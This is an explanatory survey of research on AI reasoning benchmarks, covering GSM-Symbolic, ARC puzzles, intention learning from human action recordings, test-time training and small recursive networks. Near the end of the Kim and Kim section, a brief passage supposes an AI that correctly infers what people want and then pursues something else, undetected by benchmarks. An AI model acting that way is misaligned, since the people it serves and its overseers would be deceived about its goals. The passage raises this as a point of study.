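GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen its questions, or close copies, in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Apple researchers, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The study tested 25 models.

They also made versions with a clause that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

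| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps they have seen in training. The results on problems with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point, and some of the losses in smaller models had a more mundane cause.

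*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, pointed out that the new numbers could be larger than the original ones. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated that the larger numbers in this one template would lower accuracy by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. The model's actual drop across all the templates was 5.9 points. They also noted that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance, as a person's scores would.

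*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Allowing for larger numbers removed the effect in four of those. One model's losses disappeared when it wrote its solution as Python code, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For two others, the researchers could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

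Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so chance variation is a sign of poor understanding. They had also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on the original questions and 98.3 per cent on the altered ones. Over four steps, that difference would lower the model's score by about two percentage points, but the score fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore don't explain the whole drop, at least for the smaller models.

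The clauses meant to be irrelevant lowered scores far more, even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. But many of them are not clearly irrelevant. A pupil told that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder whether to count them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. On 945 of these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the added clauses were truly irrelevant, and only the 117 questions that passed were kept. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had lost about 32 points in 2024, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

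However, the filter may have made the test too easy, because language models will probably ignore a clause that another model confidently classifies as irrelevant. A second model asked to make the same judgement kept 36 per cent of the clauses, compared with 12 per cent for the first. Some of the original answers were also plainly wrong. One question asked what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

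*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared misleading clauses with neutral ones of the same length that contained the same number. When models wrote out their steps, the neutral clauses lowered scores by about 5 points and the misleading ones by about twice as much. Filler without digits did not measurably lower scores. The drops therefore came from what the clause seemed to mean and from the spare number, rather than from the extra length.

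The weakness has lasted longer outside school mathematics. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) gave models misleading or useless information while they used software tools, and reasoning models often failed to filter it out. In most settings they handled this noise worse than models that did not reason at length, partly because they invented explanations that made it seem sensible.

### Matching patterns or deriving answers

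The argument from all these experiments is roughly that a solver with a general method should do equally well with longer numbers, another base or an irrelevant detail. Since the models did worse, the argument goes, they were matching problems to similar ones from training. But a solver with a general method would do equally well only if it hardly ever slipped and never misread a question. People who know a general method for multiplication also make more mistakes on longer numbers.

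Two findings are harder to explain as slips. GPT-4 did better in the more common number bases. Dziri and colleagues also examined correct answers to multiplications of a size absent from the training problems, and found at least one error in the written working for 82.3 per cent of them. That working could hardly have produced the correct answers, so a chain of thought is not always a record of how a model reached its result.

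Dziri and colleagues also found that models tended to succeed on problems whose partial calculations had appeared often in training. They took this as a sign of pattern matching, but the finding is only a correlation, and common calculations may also be easier.

Wu and colleagues drew the more moderate conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. This fits their results better than either extreme, since GPT-4 did much worse under most of the changed rules but usually still beat chance. People also do both when they multiply, recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 and working out the rest.

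A network may also use a method other than recall or the one taught in school. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) studied nearly 17,000 multiplications by small language models. When some of the models got one of the last digits wrong, the digit they wrote was usually still odd if the correct one was odd, and even if it was even. For example, they wrote a 4 or an 8 in place of a 6 more often than a 5. Wrong digits near the front of the number were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry.

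## October 2024: four proposed remedies, and learning intentions from action sequences

The experiments with altered arithmetic and school problems concerned only language models. In October 2024, Sejin Kim and Sundong Kim of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea released a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on System 2 reasoning. It made the broader criticism that the main approaches to ARC puzzles all fell short in generality, adaptation or both. They later rewrote it as *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment*, which makes much the same criticism but proposes different remedies.

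### What limits each approach

Kim and Kim argued that program synthesis is limited to what its DSL can express, as with the grid language that had no operation for counting cells. Language models generalise well because their training data cover so much, but they tend to interpolate between familiar patterns and do poorly on puzzles with an unfamiliar structure. Kim and Kim attributed the models' rising ARC scores mostly to larger models and more data, not to better adaptation. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had come out only a month before the paper, and they considered its ARC results inconclusive.

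Kim and Kim also discussed transformers that researchers had designed for grid puzzles, one around symmetry, another around objects and another around counting. A counting module helps when a shape's colour depends on its number of cells, but not when the rule is to slide the shape to the edge of the grid. Kim and Kim judged that these networks did not adapt at all.

The three approaches overlap more than this suggests. Greenblatt's search, for example, combined a language model with program synthesis and didn't need a small DSL. Every learner also starts with something fixed, including people, who start with core knowledge. So a system with a fixed starting point may still be able to adapt. Its starting point may be too narrow, but only experiments can settle that.

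### Two formulas

Kim and Kim define generality as a model's average chance of success on new tasks, given the knowledge K it has acquired. For N tasks T₁, T₂ and so on:

G = (1/N) Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | K)

Adaptation is the same average when each task comes with a particular environment Eᵢ:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | K, Eᵢ)

Suppose a household robot has three new tasks. The numbers are invented:

| Task | Chance of success in general | Environment | Chance of success there |
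| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a cup | 0.9 | A dark kitchen | 0.8 |
| Load a dishwasher | 0.7 | An unfamiliar machine | 0.4 |
| Fold a shirt | 0.5 | A very small table | 0.3 |
| Average | G = 0.7 | | A = 0.5 |

The 0.2 drop in awkward conditions is useful to know, but neither number measures how much the robot learned, or from how little practice. One robot might have practised in 10,000 homes and follow a fixed routine that happens to work half the time in these three. Another might have practised in a single home and work out each new appliance by pressing a few buttons. Both would score 0.5 for adaptation, although the first robot never changes its behaviour.

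The two formulas are also more similar than they look. A robot's chance of success "in general" is its average over the environments it might meet. If the three environments were a fair sample of those, G and A would be about equal. They differ in the example only because I chose hard environments for the table, and a tester could widen or narrow the gap by choosing different ones.

A measure of adaptation would need to include at least the robot's success before and after experience in the new environment, and the amount of that experience. If its success with the dishwasher rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after three attempts, it has adapted. Kim and Kim's averages are easier to estimate than Chollet's formula, but only because they leave out prior knowledge and experience.

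### Why purposes might teach more than moves

Three of the four remedies in the 2024 paper were neuro-symbolic methods, meta-learning and reinforcement learning, all already large fields. The other, learning intentions from action sequences, drew on work under way in Kim and Kim's own group.

A model can learn to imitate recorded steps by predicting the next step from the current situation. But the same step can serve different goals. Suppose a person turns a horizontal bar by 90 degrees. Their goal may be to make every bar vertical or to give every shape a quarter turn. If the next grid contains a vertical bar, only someone with the second goal would turn it. A model that has learned only to rotate bars can't determine whether to turn this one.

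Different steps can also serve the same goal. The website where the Gwangju group recorded people solving ARC puzzles had no button for cropping a grid, so people copied the shape they wanted, pasted it elsewhere and resized the grid. In one recording, someone moved a shape one cell at a time, taking 16 steps, when copying and pasting would have worked. In *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2024) measured how common such detours were by splitting the recordings into short stretches, each with a presumed purpose. About 91 per cent of the stretches looked efficient, but they contained only half of all the actions. Workarounds for missing buttons made up 4 per cent of the stretches and 28 per cent of the actions.

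A model that imitates every action therefore spends much of its training learning to work around a website's awkward interface. If it could learn that the steps amount to "crop to this shape", it could reuse that intention elsewhere.

### The recordings

The earliest of the datasets, LARC, came from a two-player game described in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021). One player looked at an ARC puzzle and wrote instructions for solving it. The other, who never saw the examples, had to draw the answer from the instructions alone. For 354 of the 400 training puzzles, at least one set of instructions worked. LARC contains the instructions and every step of the drawings.

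LARC is unusual because it pairs moves with a stated purpose. In their instructions, people used about as many phrases to tell the other player what to look for or how to check the result as to tell them what to do. Program synthesis made little use of this extra information, and Acquaviva and colleagues called their results "comically bad". The best system solved 22 of 183 test puzzles with both the examples and the instructions, and 18 with the examples alone. With the instructions alone, it solved at most one.

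O2ARC, the Gwangju group's website, lets people move, rotate, flip and copy whole objects. *ARCLE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the same operations into a reinforcement learning environment. An agent chooses one of 35 operations and the cells to apply it to, and earns a reward of 1 only if it submits exactly the right grid. A 30 by 30 grid has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible selections of cells, so an agent that acts at random will almost never earn the reward. Recordings of human actions are one way to get it started.

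The group's main collection of recordings is ARCTraj, which Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ARCTraj*, describe as having more than 10,000 attempts at the 400 training puzzles. (They give the number of participants as about 100 in one place and over 300 in another.) They compared it with H-ARC, the dataset by LeGris and colleagues, which mostly records changes to individual cells:

| | H-ARC | ARCTraj |
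| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts at the training puzzles | 7,916 | 10,672 |
| Actions on whole objects, leaving out selections | 0.9% | 37.7% |
| Distinct grids that occur in more than one attempt | 11.4% | 43.7% |

Kim, Choi and colleagues take the last row as a sign that people share intermediate goals. Some of the difference must come from the tools, though, because people will appear to agree more when the website gives them fewer ways to differ. If people paint a four-cell square one cell at a time, there are 14 partly painted grids they might pass through, depending on the order. If they select the square and paint it all at once, there are none.

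### Inferring the goal behind a move

Apart from LARC, these datasets contain moves without purposes. Kim and Kim suggested three existing tools for recovering the purposes.

Topic models, which come from document analysis, identify groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "goal", "striker" and "referee". They treat each document as a mixture of these groups. If recordings replace documents and actions replace words, "copy" and "paste" might form a group that corresponds to duplicating an object. A basic topic model ignores the order of actions, which matters here because rotating a shape and then copying it gives two rotated shapes, while copying it and then rotating the copy gives only one.

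Sequential pattern mining keeps the order of actions and searches for series that recur in many recordings, such as "copy, paste, resize". It can show that people often perform this series, but someone still has to work out that they are cropping the grid.

A hidden Markov model makes an explicit guess about the goal at every step. It assumes that a person has a goal nobody can see, that the goal may change from one step to the next, and that each goal makes some actions more likely than others. Suppose there are only two goals, "align" and "recolour", which are equally likely at the start. Each persists from one step to the next with probability 0.8. The chances of two of the possible actions are:

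| Action | If the goal is "align" | If the goal is "recolour" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Flip | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A person rotates a shape. The chance that they wanted to align the shape and rotated it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the chance that they wanted to recolour it and rotated it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given the rotation, the chance that they wanted to align it is therefore 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 per cent.

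The person may change their mind before the next action. The probability that the goal is now "align" is 0.86 × 0.8 (they kept it) plus 0.14 × 0.2 (they switched to it), or about 0.71, which leaves 0.29 for "recolour". The person then flips the shape. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a flip under that goal gives 0.71 × 0.3 = 0.214 for "align" and 0.29 × 0.1 = 0.029 for "recolour", so the probability of "align" is now about 88 per cent.

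Seeing the flip also raises the probability that the person was already trying to align when they rotated the shape, from 86 to 92 per cent. This is useful for labelling recordings, where the program can use later actions to interpret earlier ones.

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities at the outset, so a standard algorithm estimates them from the recordings by guessing the goals, adjusting the probabilities to fit the guesses, and repeating. A researcher has to decide how many goals there are and name the ones the algorithm finds, for example by calling a goal "align" if it makes "rotate" and "flip" likely.

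### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The model in the example doesn't use the grid. If two bars are already parallel, a person who wants them aligned has no reason to rotate one, but the model would still count a rotation as evidence for "align".

Inverse planning deals with this. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other's actions. It assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals reasonably well in the situation they are in, and applies Bayes' rule:

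P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal)

A program computes the first term on the right by planning what someone with that goal would do and checking how well the actual moves match. Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked where it was heading. Models of this kind predicted people's answers well, including when the figure seemed to change goals.

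Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related problem, in which the task is to infer a reward from observed behaviour rather than to find behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem has far too many solutions. For example, a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

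Researchers rule out such answers by adding assumptions, such as a preference for simple goals, or by observing people in more situations. For example, a grid that already contains a vertical bar distinguishes "make every bar vertical" from "give every shape a quarter turn", because only the second goal requires turning that bar. People also make mistakes, so a program has to allow for some moves that serve no goal, but if it allows for too many, almost any goal will again fit the actions.

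A further difficulty with ARC is that the person's final goal in any one puzzle is simply to produce the correct grid. An algorithm that concludes "this person wants the grid to look like that" is right but has learned nothing it can use on the next puzzle. It needs to describe the goal at the level of "align the bars", and choosing the right level is much the same problem as finding the rule of an ARC puzzle from a few examples.

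### What action sequences have achieved

Park, Im and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of imitation in *Unraveling the ARC Puzzle*, before Kim and Kim wrote their paper. They used a Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences to predict the next state and action. It also receives a number marking progress towards the solution. For each of four puzzles, they replayed a few good human solutions on random grids to make 10,000 training examples, then tested the network on 2,000 new grids for the same puzzle.

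| Puzzle | Imitation | Imitation, with objects marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal flip | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Tetris | 71.5% | 83.8% |
| Gravity | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| Stretch | 70.0% | 86.4% |

Park and colleagues also trained a transformer without the human steps on three of the puzzles, and it solved nothing, so the steps clearly helped. But they trained a separate network for each puzzle. An ARC solver normally has to work out a rule from about three examples, whereas these networks got 10,000 worked solutions and never had to deal with a new rule.

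Lee and colleagues' first agents in ARCLE had an even easier task. They could see the answer and only had to paint the grid to match it, using single-colour rectangles on grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. A 5 by 5 grid still allows 2,250 actions, since there are 225 possible rectangles and ten colours. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned nothing on random grids, but when the network also had to predict its rewards and the next grid, three runs out of four passed 95 per cent.

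Kim, Lee and Kim then tested intentions directly by adding them to Park and colleagues' method. They looked for "popular" grids, which many people reach on the way to a solution, and used none of the three tools from the workshop paper. A grid is popular if the number of attempts that pass through it is at least the square root of the total, so at least five of 25. Every action between two popular grids gets the same label, which stands for going from one grid to the other. Someone who copies, pastes and resizes to crop a grid would therefore produce three actions with one label.

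The network learned to predict these labels along with the next action. They tested it on four sets of 2,000 generated variations:

| Intention labels in training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.59% |
| The same meaningless label everywhere | 84.12% |
| Labels inferred from popular grids | 89.44% |
| Random labels from unrelated puzzles | 1.10% |

The network had information about objects in all four cases. Without it, adding intention labels made the results worse.

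A gain of nearly six points is respectable, and the result with meaningless labels shows that it did not come simply from having an extra thing to predict. The collapse with random labels is less informative, because false labels would damage training whether or not the true labels captured anyone's intentions.

I hesitate to call these labels intentions, however. Each label identifies two grids in one puzzle where people tended to pause. It amounts to "get from this grid to that one", which can't carry over to a new puzzle the way "align the bars" could. In the later version of their paper, Kim and Kim write that intentions often reflect transferable ideas such as grouping objects or enforcing symmetry. The experiment doesn't test that, since its labels contain no such ideas.

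Kim, Choi and colleagues list results from five kinds of method that learn from the group's recordings, with scores from 10 to 100 per cent. The scores come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other or with ARC leaderboards. The paper acknowledges that none of the methods reaches human level on unseen puzzles. It attributes this partly to ARC's difficulty and adds that ARCTraj came out late and few researchers know of it. *JaxARC* (2026) partly blames ARCLE's software, which is too slow for algorithms that need billions of steps, and presents a faster environment.

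The leading ARC systems described so far relied on hand-written operations, generated puzzles or general-purpose language models rather than on these recordings. Cost is probably part of the reason. Acquaviva and colleagues spent $3,667 to get working instructions for 354 puzzles, or about $10 each, and a language model can produce new practice puzzles for far less. The recordings also cover only public puzzles, while the hidden ones have different rules.

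Human steps have been more useful elsewhere as a starting point, as in AlphaProof's early training on human proofs. Language models also train on a great deal of text in which people explain what they are doing and why, such as worked solutions in textbooks. Kim and Kim instead proposed inferring purposes that nobody had written down. If learning from written explanations also counted as learning intentions from action sequences, the remedy would already be in wide use.

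Newer recordings may be better for learning intentions from action sequences. For the ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 people tried unfamiliar games without instructions, and the organisation released 342 step-by-step replays covering 25 of the games. Players who don't know the rules have to make some moves just to find out what happens. ARCTraj recordings can miss this exploration, because a person may work out a grid puzzle's whole rule before making a move.

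### The revised remedies

In the later version of the paper, Kim and Kim replaced the four remedies with three. The first is to turn grids into symbolic descriptions, such as a graph of objects and their relations, so that a model can apply what it learned from one puzzle to another. Intention learning is now one of several ways to obtain these descriptions.

The second proposed remedy is a feedback loop, in which a model proposes an answer, finds out what is wrong with it and tries again. One of the paper's examples is CodeIt, a system by Natasha Butt and colleagues that learns from its own failed programs. When a program produces the wrong grid, CodeIt can still use it for practice, because the program correctly solves a different puzzle whose answer is that grid.

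The third is test-time task augmentation, which makes altered copies of a puzzle while solving it and often trains the model on them. Several of the best entries in the 2024 ARC contest had done this, so the revision partly reflects what was already working. Meta-learning no longer has its own heading, and reinforcement learning is mentioned only as something to combine with the other methods in future.

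In the revision, Kim and Kim also add the argument that an AI needs System 2 reasoning to be aligned with people, meaning that it pursues their actual goals. An AI that can't generalise won't apply what it has learned about those goals to new situations, and one that can't adapt won't keep up when the goals change.

That is a reasonable argument that alignment requires these abilities, but they aren't enough. An AI could infer exactly what someone wants and then do something else. An ARC score wouldn't reveal this, because the puzzles test only whether a solver can find a rule, not whether it would rather follow a different one.

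Kim and Kim reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was around 15 per cent at the time of the revision, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations of existing reasoning strategies". Land's program scored far higher in 2026.

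## 2024 and 2025: systems that adapt to each puzzle while solving it

The leading entries in the 2024 ARC contest used test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) described one version in detail and measured what each part contributed.

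### Practising on a single puzzle

Here is a small puzzle with three examples. A dot is a black cell, and B, G and R are blue, green and red.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3        Test
B . .   . . .    . R .   . . .    G . .   . . .    . . B
. . G   . . .    . . .   . . .    . . R   . . .    R . .
. . .   B . G    . . B   . R B    . B .   G B R    . . .
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer has R and B in the corners of the bottom row. A model with fixed weights would read the examples in its prompt and write an answer. With Akyürek and colleagues' method, it practises first:

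1. The software holds out one example, say the third, as a practice question. The model sees Examples 1 and 2 and has to predict the third output, which the software already knows. Any of the three examples can be the question, and the other two can come in either order, which makes six practice puzzles.
2. The software turns, flips and recolours the practice puzzles. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square grid, including leaving it alone, so the six puzzles become 48, and swapping colours produces many more. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle.
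3. Gradient descent adjusts a small set of extra weights to make the correct outputs more likely. The model's original weights stay the same.
4. The model predicts the answer to the real test grid in several turned and flipped versions. The software then reverses each change, so that all the answers are in the original position.
5. The answers go to a vote. The software keeps the three most common answers from each kind of transformation, then submits the two most common overall, since ARC allows two attempts. It discards the extra weights before the next puzzle.

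A quarter turn clockwise changes Example 3 to this:

```
. . G    G . .
B . .    B . .
. R .    R . .
```

Cells now slide left instead of falling. A model that memorised "move everything down" would get this practice puzzle wrong, so the model has to work out the direction from the other examples, a skill it also needs for the real puzzle.

The extra weights in step 3 take little computation to train. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces W with W + UV, where U is a tall, narrow table and V is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If U has 64 columns and V has 64 rows, together they contain about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. Training U and V works like the inner loop of MAML.

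### What each part contributed

Akyürek and colleagues first trained a language model with 8 billion weights on generated puzzles in the style of ARC. The model then solved 18.3 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles without test-time training and 47.1 per cent with it. The transformed test grids and the vote were also used only for the higher score, so the weight updates were not the only difference.

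They removed one part at a time from a smaller version with a billion weights, and tested it on 80 of the puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the held-out answer, not on the other examples' outputs too | 26 |
| One set of extra weights for all the puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single input-output pairs, without other examples in the prompt | 18 |
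| No turned, flipped or recoloured copies in training | 13 |

The transformed copies mattered most. Single pairs probably work badly because one pair doesn't tell the model which way the cells should slide. The result for shared weights shows that adapting to each puzzle separately helps. The difference between 26 and 29 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had also used these 80 puzzles to choose the method's settings.

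They then applied test-time training to Li and colleagues' direct predictor, which produces the answer grid without writing a program. It scored 53 per cent alone and about 62 per cent in combination with Li and colleagues' program writer, slightly above the human average of 60.2 per cent. Test-time training also narrowed the difference between the two models. The direct predictor had previously solved only 42 per cent of the puzzles that the program writer could solve, and it now solved 73.5 per cent of them.

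### Adaptation as a separate ingredient

ARC Prize 2024 offered $600,000 for a score of 85 per cent on the private puzzles, which no team reached. But the best score rose from about 34 per cent to 55.5 per cent in five months. MindsAI achieved the best score but did not publish its code, so it was ineligible for a prize. The ARChitects won the contest with 53.5 per cent. Both teams used test-time training.

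The best score on a second leaderboard, which allowed about a thousand times as much computing, was 53.6 per cent on the semi-private puzzles. The scores are not strictly comparable because the methods and puzzles differed, but they suggest that a lack of computing had not held back earlier entries.

In their report on the contest, Chollet and colleagues write that no system that predicted answers directly with fixed weights scored above 11 per cent. They take this as evidence that systems must adapt during the test to solve new tasks. The 11 per cent can't be exact, because their own table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14 per cent on the semi-private puzzles with a plain prompt and one attempt, but that is still far below 53.5 per cent.

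Akyürek and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, because the model had the same earlier training and the same examples in both cases. The model evidently had knowledge that could help solve many more puzzles, but could not use it just by reading the examples. This supports Kim and Kim's view that a language model can be strong in generality and weak in adaptation.

Adaptation also seems distinct from multi-step reasoning. Akyürek and colleagues tried their method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, with ten examples of each and no transformed copies. Average accuracy rose from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. Matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order were among the tasks that improved most. On logical expressions such as "not (true and false)", which have to be worked out in steps, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that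 practice helps a model pick up a pattern more than it helps with step-by-step calculation, though they call the reason an open question.

### A harder set of puzzles

The ARC Prize organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe four ways of making them harder:

- A puzzle may combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes, and fit them into holes of the same shape.
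- A step may depend on the one before. The solver may have to place a series of objects, where the position of each depends on where the last one ended up.
- The context may change the rule. For example, shapes may stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.
- The puzzle may define its own symbols. A coloured rectangle with two holes might mean that every other shape with two holes should take that colour.

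The organisers also tried to remove puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs. Systems that had done well on the first version now solved almost nothing:

| System | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
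| Winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues consider scores below 5 per cent too low to mean much. Test-time training, at least in its 2024 form, was therefore not enough for these puzzles. The cause of the drop in scores is hard to identify because the new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more rules. Having to combine rules could by itself lower scores considerably. If a solver has a 0.53 probability of finding each rule, and its failures are independent, it will find all the rules in a five-rule puzzle only 4 per cent of the time.

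To check that people could solve the puzzles, the organisers paid 407 members of the public to try them in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final test sets, and at least two had to solve it. None of the participants' recorded characteristics, including experience with programming and mathematics, clearly predicted how well they did.

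Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve would still have about a 62 per cent chance of passing with ten testers. People solved 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted. They took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average, according to Chollet and colleagues. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version, instead gives about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and gave each entry 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles. NVARC, an entry by a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won with a score of 24 per cent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.5 per cent. NVIDIA credits the win to generated puzzles, test-time training and careful engineering. NVARC's published code uses a language model with 4 billion weights and comes with 103,000 generated puzzles and 3.2 million transformed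 ones. Its success therefore depended on extensive preparation for this kind of puzzle as well as on adaptation.

Commercial models scored higher but cost more. At the end of the contest, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 per puzzle.

### Refinement loops in program text

The organisers named the "refinement loop" as the theme of 2025. In this loop, a solver proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to revise it until the solution fits or the budget runs out.

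On the puzzle with falling cells, a language model might first write a program that moves each coloured cell down by one, unless it is already at the bottom. In Example 1, this puts the green cell in the right place but leaves the blue one too high. The software runs the program, finds the mistake and shows it to the model. If the model changes "down by one" to "down as far as possible", the program fits all three examples, and the software runs it on the test grid.

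Greenblatt's search in 2024 included a round of repairs like this. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Berman's first system, which extended the idea into a full evolutionary search and achieved the 53.6 per cent on the second leaderboard. The language model writes Python functions, the software keeps those that do best on the examples, and the model uses them to write the next generation. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a system by Eric Pang also builds a library of useful routines as it works, much as DreamCoder did.

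The loop can only improve on what the model can propose. Trelis' *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports one such attempt, which scored under 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. With a stronger model, the gains can be large. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

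ARC Prize writes that "refinement is intelligence". That seems too strong, because a refinement loop needs some way to detect mistakes. Every ARC puzzle provides one by including examples with known answers, but someone deciding whether to change jobs has no such examples to check the decision against.

### Refinement in weights

Test-time training is also a refinement loop. The model predicts a held-out answer, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The "program" being refined is the set of weights, which nobody can read.

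In 2025 several researchers did this without a language model, starting from small networks with random weights. The smallest was CompressARC, with 76,000 weights. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu use it to ask whether compressing information can produce intelligent behaviour by itself. They train the network on one puzzle only, to find the shortest description that reproduces the examples. A rule is shorter than a list of every cell, so a short description tends to contain the rule, which also gives the missing answer. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

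The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore laboratory Sapient released in June 2025, attracted more attention. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million weights, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The network has two modules, a design inspired by the brain. One updates often and works out details, and the other updates less often and plans. The network also feeds its result back into itself and revises its answer over as many as 16 rounds.

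ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which of these features mattered. On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score on the public puzzles by at most about five points. The rounds of revision mattered far more. The first round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score.

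Much of the benefit of the extra rounds came from training the network to improve imperfect answers. A network trained with up to 16 rounds did more than 15 points better than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer. Using more rounds to answer may matter more on other problems. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which worked mainly with Sudoku and mazes, found that networks with this kind of loop steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while other designs continued to get more than 30 cells wrong.

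### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the two modules and the analogy with the brain. The Tiny Recursive Model is a single network *f* with two layers and about 7 million weights. It works with the question *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of working notes *z*, all in the form of numbers. In each pass through the loop, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

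z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z)

The network goes through this loop three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. During training, the software compares *y* with the correct answer after each round and adjusts the weights. The next round starts from the *y* and *z* of the previous one, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. The network stores only two layers, but using them for seven updates per loop, three loops per round and 16 rounds gives the effect of 672 layers.

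The network stores its notes separately from its answer because it would lose the record of how it got there if it kept only the answer, and would have to store the answer among the notes if it kept only those. With the two separate, it solved 87.4 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 such puzzles, compared with 71.9 per cent when they were combined. A version with four layers and fewer updates solved 79.5 per cent, and an ordinary network with 27 million weights solved none. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the small training set, but has no theory to explain why looping works so much better than adding layers.

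On the public evaluation puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower, at 37.0 and 4.9 per cent, while Grok-4 scored much higher, at 66.7 and 16.0 per cent.

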